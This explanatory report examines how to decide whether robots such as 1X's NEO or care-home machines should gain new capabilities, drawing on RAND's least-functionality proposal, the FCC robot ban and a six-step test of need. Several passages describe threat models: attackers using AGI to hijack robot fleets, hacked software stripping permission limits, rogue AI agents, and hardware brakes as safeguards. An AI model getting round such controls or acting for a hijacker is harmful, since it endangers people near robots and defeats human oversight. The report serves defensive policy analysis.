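# Deciding Whether a Robot Should Get a New Capability

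## What it means to give a robot a capability

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and acts on the physical world. A capability is something a robot can do, given its body, sensors, software and connections, such as climbing stairs, folding a towel or lifting a patient. Robots gain capabilities in ordinary ways. For example, a manufacturer sends out an update, a hospital buys a new gripper, or a city council lets a delivery robot leave the university campus and use the public pavement. Each change affects what the robot might do to the people around it, and someone could have refused to make the change.

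Whoever decides whether to give a robot a new capability has to determine whether it meets a need, what harm it could do through accident or misuse, how much evidence to require beforehand, and how to release it gradually and withdraw it if problems arise. Engineers and regulators make such decisions, but so do ward managers and councillors who have never worked with a robot. The terms need to be defined first, because everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish between what a robot can do, what it is allowed to do, and how much of it the robot does on its own.

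### Capability, permission and autonomy level

Suppose a two-armed, roughly human-shaped robot carries supplies around a warehouse all night. Its owner then moves it, with the same software, to a care home, where a resident asks it for her insulin. The robot has the same arms and cameras as before, so it could fetch the insulin, but it isn't allowed to. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots from the firm Wybe Labs, uses both settings. In its insulin example, the robot should recognise that it has no authority to give medicine, decline without distressing the resident, call the nursing staff and record what happened.

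Permission is what a robot may do for a given task, place and group of people. Eide and Holt treat capability as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its setting, which includes the applicable law, the people present and the arrangements for oversight. For them, one permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. The distinction between capability and permission does not depend on the paper's numerical thresholds, which nobody has yet validated, or on the three schemes it recommends, two of which Wybe Labs wrote.

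A robot's capability can change from place to place. A robot that walks well on a warehouse floor may stumble on a care home's rugs. *Robotic capabilities framework* (Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a capability as a potential ability whose exercise depends on conditions. The places, conditions and times in which a robot may use a capability are its operating domain. Google DeepMind (2026) gives an example in the safety notes for a model that runs on board a robot. The company tested the model mainly on two-armed tasks done standing still, and places the risks of moving platforms and whole-body control outside the notes' scope. A buyer who installs that model on a walking robot is using it outside the domain that the tests cover.

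The autonomy level is how much of a task the robot decides and does without a person. Eide and Holt use six:

- A0, teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance
- A1, assisted execution
- A2, supervised task autonomy
- A3, conditional autonomy
- A4, limited high autonomy
- A5, open autonomy, with no supervision or fixed limits

The rules offer no route to approval for A5, on the grounds that the available evidence cannot support it. The warehouse robot could in principle work at A4, while clinical actions are limited to A1 and remain the responsibility of a health worker.

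All three ideas apply to the NEO home robot from the American company 1X. At one of the first press trials, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. The trial therefore showed that NEO's body could do these chores, if poorly, but not whether NEO could do them alone. Permission is a separate matter. 1X blocks all cooking at launch, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

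A single autonomy number gives a buyer less information than it seems to. Carmakers commonly use six levels, defined by the engineering body SAE, that sort vehicles by how much a human takes part in the driving. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) points out that two cars at the same level can drive very differently. California instead chose to count how often the automated system disengages, but a company can improve that count by choosing easy routes, hours or weather. Reporting more than one number takes more work, but a hospital would need to know the four things that *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting together for medical robots: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI recommends; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who approves high-risk actions and answers for them.

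### How a capability arrives

A new capability is easiest to notice when it comes from new hardware. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Global Times, 2026) describes how the Chinese firm Robot++ mounts a humanoid upper body on a wall-climbing base and swaps the tools at the ends of its arms for inspection, welding, cleaning or grinding. An arm that held a sensor in the morning can hold a welding torch in the afternoon, which changes the risk to anyone standing next to it.

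Software is harder to see than hardware. A traditional factory arm welds the same joint thousands of times because an engineer programmed it for that joint. The most ambitious work on handling objects now relies instead on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks uses one. Such a network can turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so teaching it a new skill mostly means showing it new examples.

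Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes how the company got its parcel-sorting humanoid to fold towels by adding only a dataset. Figure kept the same physical platform, network architecture and training settings. A robot that gains a skill this way looks the same before and after the update.

In January, 1X (2026) announced an update that lets its robot NEO generate video of what it might do next and convert the video into movements. The company said NEO can now attempt tasks with no examples in its training data, and listed ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair among its demonstrations. If that works outside a demonstration, an owner can get a new capability by asking for it, and a permission for "household tasks" would cover brushing a child's hair even though no one had considered it.

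The new capability also doesn't have to come from the manufacturer. In May, the Chinese robot maker Unitree opened an app store for its G1 humanoid, where the first actions included dancing, boxing and striding, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). Owners can install an action from the cloud with one tap and upload actions they have trained themselves for others to download.

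Not every update works. Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer, meaning success with new objects or in new places, and they advise against assuming it. The best recent result for homes comes from Figure, whose Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to it, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, so data alone produced a large gain, but the robot still failed nearly half of its trials.

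Finally, people can widen a robot's permissions without changing the machine. An owner might let a robot into a bathroom that was off limits, or a hospital might let its delivery robot run at night with no porter nearby. The robot has no new abilities, but it now does something new among different people, and the effect on them is much the same as if an engineer had added the function. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from a group of laboratories in China and Hong Kong, lists changes in hardware, software, tools and task scope as things that can alter both capability and risk. It also warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. On that view, a change of permission should require the same written request as a new arm.

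### Writing the request

A capability request is a written statement of the capability sought, the robot, the task, the operating domain and the supervision. It is best to begin with the task. Gyagenda and Roth divide a robot's capabilities into requisite ones, the smallest set without which it cannot do the task, and auxiliary ones, which make it more versatile or robust. Suppose a care home wants a robot to carry lunch trays from the kitchen to the dining room. It has to know where it is, plan a path, detect people and obstacles, hold a tray level and stop. Chatting with residents, climbing stairs and opening bedroom doors are extras. (The rule of least functionality, under which a system has only the functions its task requires, would strike them out.)

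The requisite list also needs a standard of performance. Gyagenda and Roth count a capability as existing only if it is accurate and quick enough for the task, and they measure its reliability as a ratio:

reliability = required variance ÷ measured variance

The score is zero whenever the measured variance is larger than the required variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely errors scatter. Suppose a robot must place trays on a sideboard with a standard deviation of at most 2 centimetres. A robot with a measured standard deviation of 1 centimetre scores 4, since 2² ÷ 1² = 4. A robot that measures 3 centimetres scores zero, which means it lacks the capability for this task.

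This definition works for judging whether a robot is useful, but it misleads anyone estimating harm. A robot that scores zero will still attempt the task if nothing prevents it, and the failed attempts are the ones that spill hot soup on someone. A request should therefore list everything the robot will try to do as well as what it does reliably.

Wording causes trouble too, even among specialists. Ianniello and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that engineers, designers and workers could share, and settled on nine terms: sense, reason, change behaviour, handle goals, learn, make decisions, move, communicate and manipulate. Three robotics experts then independently used the terms to describe four commercial robots: the humanoid Digit, the bin-carrying SkyPod, the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal and the box-unloading Stretch. (The paper's text sometimes says five robots, but it names four.)

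The experts agreed on a good deal. They generally judged that none of the machines learns during everyday use, and they described Stretch's box handling in much the same way. But they disagreed on whether Digit, which walks on two legs, can "move". One wrote that it had no movement interaction, another just wrote "yes", and the third thought that it moved robustly only on flat floors in predictable surroundings. They also disagreed on whether Stretch makes a decision when it picks which box to take next. One said it does, one said that the robot makes no decisions, and one called its decisions low-level. Their disagreement about Digit's senses would worry a care home. One expert recorded that Digit did not yet detect humans or animals, while another expected its sensors to give it a clear picture of its surroundings.

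The study was small, with three experts and four robots, and the paper reports no statistical measure of agreement. Some entries contain remarks such as "as far as I can find", so the experts evidently relied at least partly on public material, and some of their disagreement may come from what the manufacturers leave out. A hospital relying on a brochure would have the same problem, though. The team also tried the vocabulary on 35 students, who had a 15-minute explanation and 45 minutes to design a workplace robot. Every group finished, but the team does not present the exercise as a validation, and no workers took part in either activity.

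If three roboticists can't agree on what "move" means for a walking robot, a request for one that "assists at mealtimes" will leave the manufacturer, the manager and the insurer approving different things. Ianniello and colleagues conclude that each term needs a short practical prompt to pin down its scope. A decision-maker can go a step further and replace the verb with something an observer could check. "Senses people" becomes "stops at least half a metre short of a person who steps into its path". The rest of the lunch request might look like this, with invented figures:

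| What to fix | Too vague | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot version | Our delivery robot | Named model and software build; no learning on site; no updates without a new request |
| Task | Helps with lunch | Carries covered trays from the kitchen hatch to the dining-room sideboard |
| Tools | Standard hands | Tray gripper only |
| Payload | Light loads | One tray, at most 3 kg |
| People nearby | Residents | Up to 20 residents, some with dementia or walking frames; no physical contact |
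| Place and time | Ground floor | Kitchen corridor and dining room, dry floor, 11:30 to 13:30 |
| Supervision | Staff available | One trained carer in sight with a stop control; no remote operators |

Governments already define robot capabilities by measurable thresholds when they want a rule to be enforceable. China's new export controls, which take effect on December 29, cover certain legged robots that meet any of several thresholds, including a speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a jump of 60 centimetres or a climb over a 30-centimetre obstacle. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026) gives the full list. An exporter can test a robot against these numbers, but not against a word like "agile".

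### Where robots stand in late 2026

General-purpose robots, which can do many kinds of task, are now on sale to households. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X (2026) said in April that it had sold its entire first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025, and that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production. These sales were pre-orders with a refundable $200 deposit, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of deliveries. Accounts differ on whether deliveries have begun. Eide and Holt wrote in September that 1X was shipping NEO, but in October Market Business News still described home deliveries as a company plan.

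Most humanoids come from China. An industry ministry official said in October that the country had produced more than 40,000 by the end of June, across more than 400 models, and expected to pass 100,000 for the year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts China's share of world shipments at 97% for the first three quarters. It adds that factories do not yet use humanoids at scale as a productivity tool, and that companies such as Unitree have sold thousands of them to universities and other robot makers for research. An industry report released at a Beijing robot conference in August cited shipments as evidence of routine deployment at scale. Shipments alone can't show that, because they include robots in university laboratories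 as well as those on production lines.

A product liability litigator writing on Mondaq finds that the United States has no coherent federal framework for humanoids in the home, only general product liability law and about 20 differing state privacy laws. In July the Federal Communications Commission added "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk, but that measure concerns foreign supply chains, not what a robot may do in a home. China is moving towards rules on what robots may do. Its industry ministry announced in early December that it would consult the public on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. 24 Chasa (2026) reports that the standard would require users to confirm any intimate physical contact explicitly and in advance. If the litigator is right about American law, 1X could lift NEO's block on cooking without asking any agency first,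 and a court would review that decision only after someone got hurt.

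## Should every added capability have to be justified?

There are two possible starting rules. Under the first, a robot may have a capability unless someone shows that it would do harm. Under the second, the robot goes without the capability until someone shows a reason to add it. If 1X can let NEO cook first and answer for it in court later, the first rule in effect applies under American law, and whoever objects must produce the evidence. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but to different decisions when little is known, as is normal with a new capability.

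In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, Adam Thierer (2014) argues that lawmakers should allow innovation in robotics by default, treat innovators as innocent until proven guilty, and leave injuries to product liability and other existing law. He would have them intervene in advance only where a thorough benefit-cost analysis documents a clear need. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) includes a similar exception for inventions when there is a compelling case that they will seriously harm society.

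The opposing view is usually called the precautionary principle. ITIF (2019), an American think tank that opposes it, describes it as putting the burden of proof on those who propose a technology that may carry a risk. A Hawaii bill on AI adopted the principle in nearly those terms, and Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the bill to attack it. In a white paper introduced by Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir reply that critics caricature precaution as hatred of machines. They say precaution means considering possible harms and acting before anyone is certain of them.

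The Hawaii bill would require an innovator to show that a technology does no harm. A hospital could also require the innovator to show that the technology is useful to the hospital. A microphone on a robot lawnmower might be safe but still fail the usefulness test.

### RAND's case for the minimum

The second test is central to a proposal that the American research organisation RAND published in September 2025. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that attackers could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to take over large numbers of robots. They borrow their remedy, least functionality, from computer security.

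The original rule is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the American standards institute. It says an organisation should configure each system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission, and prohibit or restrict the functions, connections and software it doesn't need. The reasoning is that products often arrive with unnecessary services switched on, and that running several services on one component is convenient but riskier than running one. An organisation can go further by periodically removing what its systems no longer need, or by allowing only hardware on an approved list.

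For software, NIST offers a choice between allowing every program except those on a banned list and banning every program except those on an approved list. These are the same two starting rules, and NIST puts both under least functionality. So an organisation that accepts the principle still has to decide whether to allow a program nobody has thought about.

Vermeer and colleagues argue that when a robot enters a new setting or takes on a new use, its capability should be kept to a minimum and any addition should be justified. As robots become more capable, regulators would demand this justification, and they would probably need new standards and ways of testing to do so. Designers would leave out sensors the task doesn't require, limit speed and turning force to what the task needs, and not fit arms to a robot that doesn't handle anything. They would also install no more computing power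 than the robot needs, because a robot that can't run a large AI model is less useful to an attacker who has such a model.

Least functionality is one part of a wider scheme, which RAND draws as a pyramid with three layers:

- **Safe design**, at the base. Software should fail gracefully, a broken robot should move somewhere harmless and wait, and people should monitor the crucial points of hazardous operations.
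- **Security**, in the middle, against both physical tampering and hacking.
- **Law and incentives**, at the top. These include liability for manufacturers, safety standards, rules on use and, for a few combinations of capabilities, outright bans.

How much of the top layer applies depends on the robot and where it works. A robot built only to vacuum floors should usually be allowed in homes and offices with few rules, but it might need more near vulnerable people or on a military base. RAND would keep it out of a military command centre, because the risk of spying and sabotage far outweighs the little labour it would save. A humanoid that combines mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run AGI might need careful regulation or a ban even where the vacuum needs neither.

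### What a robot without arms can't do

The best argument for least functionality is that a robot's hardware limits the harm it can do. A robot with no arms can't pick up a knife, whoever is controlling it. RAND illustrates this by comparing a hacked Roomba with a hacked humanoid. The same limit also protects against errors in the robot's own software, so a decision-maker doesn't have to predict which kind of failure will occur.

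Limiting what a robot is permitted to do is a weaker safeguard than limiting what it is able to do. A care home may forbid its humanoid to enter the kitchen, and the humanoid may reliably obey, but an attacker who replaces its software can remove that restriction and still use the robot's arms. This is why Vermeer and colleagues describe highly capable robots as one software update or hack away from acting for someone else.

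But a robot with a small body can still do serious harm. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), the US government cites a flaw found early that year in its case against foreign robots. The flaw opened thousands of robots in people's homes to outsiders, who could get live camera pictures, microphone audio and floor plans. A robot doesn't need an arm to leak these, so a buyer applying least functionality should ask about the microphone as well as the motors.

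RAND's other main argument is that designs, standards and system architectures are still fairly cheap to change, and will become harder to change as robots spread and people grow used to them. RAND gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible for hardware. A company can leave an arm off a drawing for almost nothing, while removing it from 10,000 robots already sold would require a recall. The argument is less convincing for software, because a manufacturer can disable a function remotely if it has kept the means to do so and the owner's robot still accepts its updates.

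Acting early also means knowing less about what people will want the robot to do, which is a problem for any rule that starts from a list of necessary tasks.

### The case for general-purpose robots

Robots are moving from doing one job to doing many, as computers did, according to GAO's *On the Horizon*, an April 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office. The comparison supports the defenders of general-purpose robots. Most organisations run many programs on the same kind of computer, and NIST's least-functionality rule works by switching off what each organisation doesn't need, without requiring a separate machine for every program. Someone could accept the rule for a robot's software but reject it for the robot's body.

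The economic argument is that one versatile robot may cost less per task than several specialised ones. NEO costs $20,000. If a single-purpose robot cost $8,000, a figure used here only for illustration, covering two tasks would cost $16,000 and covering three would cost $24,000, so the general-purpose robot would be cheaper from the third task. That assumes it does each task as well as a specialised robot, which is doubtful given Helix 2.5's results in unfamiliar homes. Neither RAND nor GAO gives a cost per task, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

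A general-purpose robot doesn't have to look like a person, either. Walking over rough ground on two rigid legs can require very complex software. GAO describes an experimental robot called GOAT, short for "Good Over All Terrains", that changes shape. It rolls downhill as a sphere and drives on flat ground, which makes it faster and simplifies the software. For a buyer who needs a robot to cross rough ground, the least human-looking option may also be the cheapest and the least able to misuse kitchen equipment.

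Humanoid makers say that governments should help them. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, proposes a federal policy to enable large-scale deployment and reduce the cost of adopting humanoids. The company, which has an interest in the outcome, says that lack of capability is not the obstacle. McKinsey's *A leap in automation* is more cautious about the present. It notes that few general-purpose robots work at scale, partly because programming them for many physical tasks took so much effort, though McKinsey expects newer software to change this.

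The most serious objection to withholding a capability is that people who would have benefited from it lose that help. GAO gives the example of robots rescuing people stranded by a hazardous waste spill that human rescuers cannot enter. Nobody can list in advance every task a disaster will require, so a robot with only the planned functions might be unable to turn a crucial valve. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about everyday life in *Embodied AI*. Self-driving cars already help people with impaired mobility travel, and future robots could fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations shrink. They also warn that adding rules without regard to existing ones could make robots less safe, and they point to confusing overlaps between the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules. They still want mandatory testing and certification.

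Extra equipment can also make a robot safer. According to GAO, a robot that handles many objects needs cameras to find them, pressure sensors to detect contact and force sensors to avoid crushing them. Four of RAND's nine sample policies would give robots more ways to send or receive signals: a secure channel for human controllers, receivers for keep-away warnings, receivers for safe shutdown, and a beacon that announces the robot's location and status. All four are meant for safety, but the receivers would also have to be secured against attackers.

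The conflict mostly goes away if "what the task requires" includes doing the task safely. Detecting people is already on the tray-carrying robot's list of requirements, so the sensor is justified, but storing video of them probably isn't. The person writing the request has to treat safety equipment as part of the task from the start, however, or a strict reviewer will remove it as an extra.

### Keeping the capability and limiting its use

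Defenders of general-purpose robots can also point to gentler options than removing a capability. GAO suggests that even when a robot could plan and carry out a pipeline repair by itself, its designer could add software that makes it wait for human confirmation at every step. The robot then loses some autonomy but keeps its versatility. Such software helps against mistakes, but if it runs on the same computer as everything else, a hacker who breaks in may be able to switch it off.

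In *AI robots can go rogue*, Fazl Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that their arms cannot enter, so that people are protected even when the AI is wrong. To the extent that the robot's main software cannot override them, these protections come closer to the certainty of not giving the robot an arm.

For the newest robots, some outside limit of this kind may be the only practical form of least functionality. NIST's approved list works because an ordinary computer runs separate programs, and someone can approve one and refuse another. A robot controlled by a single large network doesn't have a separate program for folding towels. If NEO can attempt tasks missing from its training data, as 1X says, a reviewer has no complete list of its skills to shorten. Vermeer and colleagues suggest controlling mobile robots with narrow AI, specialised for navigation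 and the task at hand, instead of AGI. That would restore something like a list, but the robots would lose the flexibility that customers are paying for.

### Rules that catch the wrong robots

A hospital can apply least functionality to one machine at a time, but a legislature has to define a whole class of machines, and some attempts to do so have gone wrong. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (Alden and Michael, 2026) examines two bills in the US Congress. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025 defines a humanoid by its resemblance to the human form, which leaves it unclear whether a two-armed robot on wheels counts. The GUARD Act of 2026 refers to robots that move on two or four limbs, so it excludes the wheeled robot and any six-legged one. Yet the wheeled robot could leak data or fall under remote control just as easily as a walking one.

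Alden and Michael would rather "regulate autonomy, not anatomy". That would fix the problem of wheels, but autonomy is a poor guide to what a hijacked robot could do, because the hijacker can make the decisions. NEO had almost no autonomy at its press trial but could still open a fridge. A definition based on measurable physical abilities, like the speeds and jump heights in China's export controls, would handle this case better, although it would not cover the microphone.

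Vermeer and colleagues at RAND concede much of this. They say that malicious builders will ignore a ban, that legitimate ones may follow its wording while avoiding its purpose, and that inspectors may struggle to keep up with the number of robots. They accept that robots' benefits probably outweigh their risks in most contexts, and they find few if any ways to restrict combinations of capabilities everywhere without economic cost. They still recommend restricting the spread of certain capabilities as the most effective strategy, though they admit they don't know how much it would cost.

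No one appears to have published a direct reply to the proposal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the proposal, describes an exercise run four times with participants playing senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants stressed preparing before a crisis, particularly by making infrastructure more resilient and learning to identify an attacker quickly. The exercise didn't test whether giving robots fewer capabilities would have reduced the damage.

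The United States has adopted a rule that withholds authorisation by default, though for a different reason. Since the Federal Communications Commission listed "advanced robotic devices" in July, new foreign-produced models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale unless the Department of War grants an exemption (FCC, 2026). According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), the listing covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. It excludes certain medical and mobility devices.

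An FCC spokesperson confirmed that this includes robot vacuums, The Decoder reports. A robot vacuum, which RAND would usually leave almost alone, therefore needs an exemption if it is made abroad, while a humanoid that meets the test for American production does not. The burden of proof has shifted to the manufacturer, but what it has to prove has little to do with whether anyone needs the robot's capabilities.

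The exemptions so far confirm this. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two went to the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER in September. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) reports that a floor cleaner from Matic Robots followed. All three exemptions depend on the companies following through on plans to manufacture in the United States. Reason's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Robots, Including Roombas* (2026) cites the journalist Sean Hollister's complaint that the application contains no questions about security. Steptoe says the government evaluates whether a device poses a national security risk, so applications may get more scrutiny than the form suggests.

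Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* defends the ban's timing, arguing that the government acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment had been. It also welcomes the protected market for American firms. In Semafor's *Robots get better at handling unpredictability* (2026), the China technology specialist Kyle Chan says the ban could slow American innovation, since many researchers and start-ups in the US train and test their software on Chinese robots. Both could be right. RAND argues for acting early so that designs can be changed while they are cheap to change, but a ban based on country of origin can leave a robot's design unchanged.

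### Choosing a starting rule

Much of the disagreement is over who applies the rule. In NIST's version, an organisation decides which functions are essential to its own mission and bears the consequences if it decides badly. If a hospital leaves a robot's stair-climbing switched off, it doesn't stop anyone else from using that feature. Thierer aims his objections at governments, which can deny a capability to millions of people who would have accepted the risk. RAND extends the organisation's rule to regulators without really addressing this difference. A legislature needs much stronger grounds for applying least functionality than a buyer, who can follow it on fairly modest ones.

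Investigating a harm is also separate from deciding what happens in the meantime. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) uses an economic model to compare investigation by companies with investigation by regulators. Companies can investigate early but must divert resources from innovation, while regulators usually investigate once a product is on sale. The paper finds that early investigation by the company isn't always efficient, and that in some cases the regulator should do all the investigating. A hospital could require a reason for every new function and still rely on a public body for the tests.

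Whether a capability should have to be justified depends on how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, and how many robots it could affect. Under the permissive rule, as Technology Liberation Front defines it, society can deal with problems later. That is reasonable for a torn shirt, which the owner can replace, but a later response can't undo a death or the harm of strangers listening to a family's conversations. In a Carnegie Mellon University news article, Lindahl (2025) quotes the researcher Rumaisa Azeem applying this reasoning to AI that directs robots around vulnerable people. Azeem wants such AI to meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug, which companies have to test before they sell.

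The number of robots affects how many people a fault injures before the manufacturer can correct it. Suppose a fault injures someone once in every 10,000 days of robot use, and the manufacturer takes a week to withdraw the capability after the first injury. With ten robots, the first injury would come after about 1,000 days on average, and there would very probably be no second. With 10,000 robots, it would come after about a day, and roughly seven more people would be hurt during the week. The benefits also grow with the fleet, so its size alone doesn't determine whether a capability should have to be justified. But if a bad update or an attacker makes all 10,000 robots fail on the same afternoon, there is no early injury to learn from, and a rule that relies on correcting problems as they appear fails.

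Applied to four imaginary requests, these considerations might give the following:

| Requested capability | Serious harm to consider | Can anyone undo it? | Robots exposed together | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a new kind of garment | Torn clothing | Yes, cheaply | Any number | Allow unless someone shows harm |
| Carry hot drinks among care-home residents | A severe burn | Often not | One home's robots | Withhold until someone shows a reason |
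| Record sound in private homes | Strangers hear private conversations | No | Every robot with the same flaw | Withhold until someone shows a reason |
| Accept movement commands from the manufacturer over the internet | Injuries in many homes at once | No | The whole fleet | Withhold, and require an unusually strong reason |

The first row applies only if the robot already has the arms and strength it needs, and folding gives it no new way to hurt anyone. If the garment required a stronger gripper, the request would belong further down the table, because the robot would keep the gripper after folding the laundry.

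## How to test whether a capability is needed

Anyone who wants to add a capability to a robot has to show that it is needed. A capability is needed if it would meet a stated goal that matters and no acceptable, less risky alternative would meet that goal as well. The alternative has to be acceptable because some options are cheap and effective but wrong, such as strapping care home residents into bed, which would prevent most falls at night.

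People often mistake demand for need. 1X's 10,000 pre-orders show that many people want a NEO, but not whether a dishwasher or a weekly cleaner would have served them as well. Fear also produces demand. In *The school shooting industry is worth billions*, a woman Anderson interviewed asked how anyone could refuse a product that might save their child's life. Her reaction is understandable, but it would be the same whether or not the product worked.

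Convenience is a good reason to buy something harmless, but a weak reason to expose other people to a serious risk. Technical possibility is not a reason to add a capability, but it does put pressure on decision-makers, because a company that can add a skill with a new dataset, as Figure did with towel folding, can offer it before anyone has asked for it.

### Six steps, in order

1. State the goal without naming the robot.
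2. Measure how often the problem occurs and how bad it is.
3. List the alternatives, including no robot, a simpler tool, a person, remote control and a lower autonomy level.
4. Compare what each option adds to the best of the others.
5. Ask who benefits and who bears the risk.
6. Write down what finding would show that there is no need.

Suppose a care home with 40 residents is considering a robot that patrols the bedrooms at night. (All the figures in this example are invented.) "We need a robot to patrol at night" can't serve as the goal, because only a robot could meet it. "A resident who falls at night gets help within ten minutes" leaves the method open. The home's records show 60 falls at night last year, and in 24 of them help took longer than ten minutes. The manager decides that six late responses a year would be tolerable, and estimates what each option would achieve:

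| Option | Late responses a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | 24 | Residents lie on the floor |
| Hourly rounds instead of two-hourly | 15 | Wakes light sleepers |
| Camera robot driven by a remote nurse | 10 | A stranger sees into bedrooms |
| One more night carer | 9 | Wages |
| Bed sensors | 8 | False alarms |
| Patrol robot that moves by itself | 6 | Cameras in bedrooms, collisions in the dark |
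| Bed sensors and hourly rounds | 5 | False alarms, some broken sleep |
| Bed sensors, hourly rounds and patrol robot | 4 | All of the above except the remote nurse and the wages |

Compared with doing nothing, the robot prevents 18 late responses a year, which is the figure a supplier would quote. Sensors and hourly rounds do slightly better than the robot alone, and adding the robot to them prevents just one more late response a year, so the home would be accepting cameras in 40 bedrooms to prevent that one.

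The home can easily check the estimates for sensors and rounds by trying both for three months. It would see only about 15 falls in that time, enough to tell whether late responses have dropped sharply, but far too few to distinguish five late responses a year from six. Many people who request a new capability reject the alternatives without trying them. California law requires police forces to consider alternatives before they acquire certain robots, but most buyers have no such duty.

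Residents who fall and the night staff benefit, and the owner may too if the robot makes it possible to employ fewer carers. Every resident loses privacy, including those who never fall and those who can't consent because of dementia. If the owner gains most and the residents bear most of the risk, the owner shouldn't be the only one judging whether the gain is worth it.

For the last step, the manager might write that the home doesn't need the robot if sensors and hourly rounds bring late responses down to six a year. She should write this before the trial. Otherwise, once the sensors have met the ten-minute target, someone who wants the robot can change it to five.

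### Finding the lowest sufficient autonomy level

A single autonomy level doesn't help much with the third step, because a machine may do one part of a task alone and leave another part to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions, each of which can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic:

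- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing what to do
- carrying out the choice

Responding to a fall at the care home takes four steps: noticing that a resident has left her bed, working out whether she has fallen, deciding whom to send, and helping her. The delays arise at the start, because nobody knows that she has fallen. A sensor under the mattress automates the first step. If it sounded an alarm every time someone got up, 30 residents who each get up twice a night would set off 60 alarms, nearly all of them for a trip to the toilet. So the home also automates part of the second step, by sounding the alarm only if the resident hasn't returned within five minutes. The carer still has five minutes to reach her, and still makes the decisions and gives the help.

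The model's four main criteria concern the people who work with the automation, since it changes their work as well as replacing some of it. These criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (whether people know what is going on), complacency, and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how risky the consequences of its decisions are, and how easily it fits with other systems.

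A buyer who looks only at reliability could miss how the sensors change the carers' behaviour. Suppose the sensors catch 59 of the year's 60 falls, which makes them over 98% reliable. If the carers trust them so much that they stop making rounds, the resident whose fall was missed may not be found until morning, so the home has become more dangerous for her.

The buyer can use the model to find the lowest level of autonomy that meets the goal. She starts with all four functions manual and raises the autonomy of only the function that is preventing success. After each increase she checks the effects on people, then the secondary criteria, and she stops when the goal is met. She still has to decide how much extra workload or lost skill is too much, because the criteria don't include limits.

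Less autonomy doesn't always mean more human control, either. Critics have objected to an older ten-level scale of automation because it suggests that each gain in automation must reduce human control. The bed sensor adds automation but also increases the carer's control, because it lets her respond to falls she would otherwise have missed.

### Axon's Taser drones for schools

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, tried to justify a new capability with a very rare event. In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, Axon announced that it was developing small, remotely operated drones with Tasers that could incapacitate a gunman in under 60 seconds. The plan also included shared camera feeds and virtual-reality training for police. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to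 fire sprinklers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Axon's AI Ethics Board, a group of outside experts, had spent more than a year considering a different proposal for the same device, in which police would use a Taser drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. A few weeks before the announcement, the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

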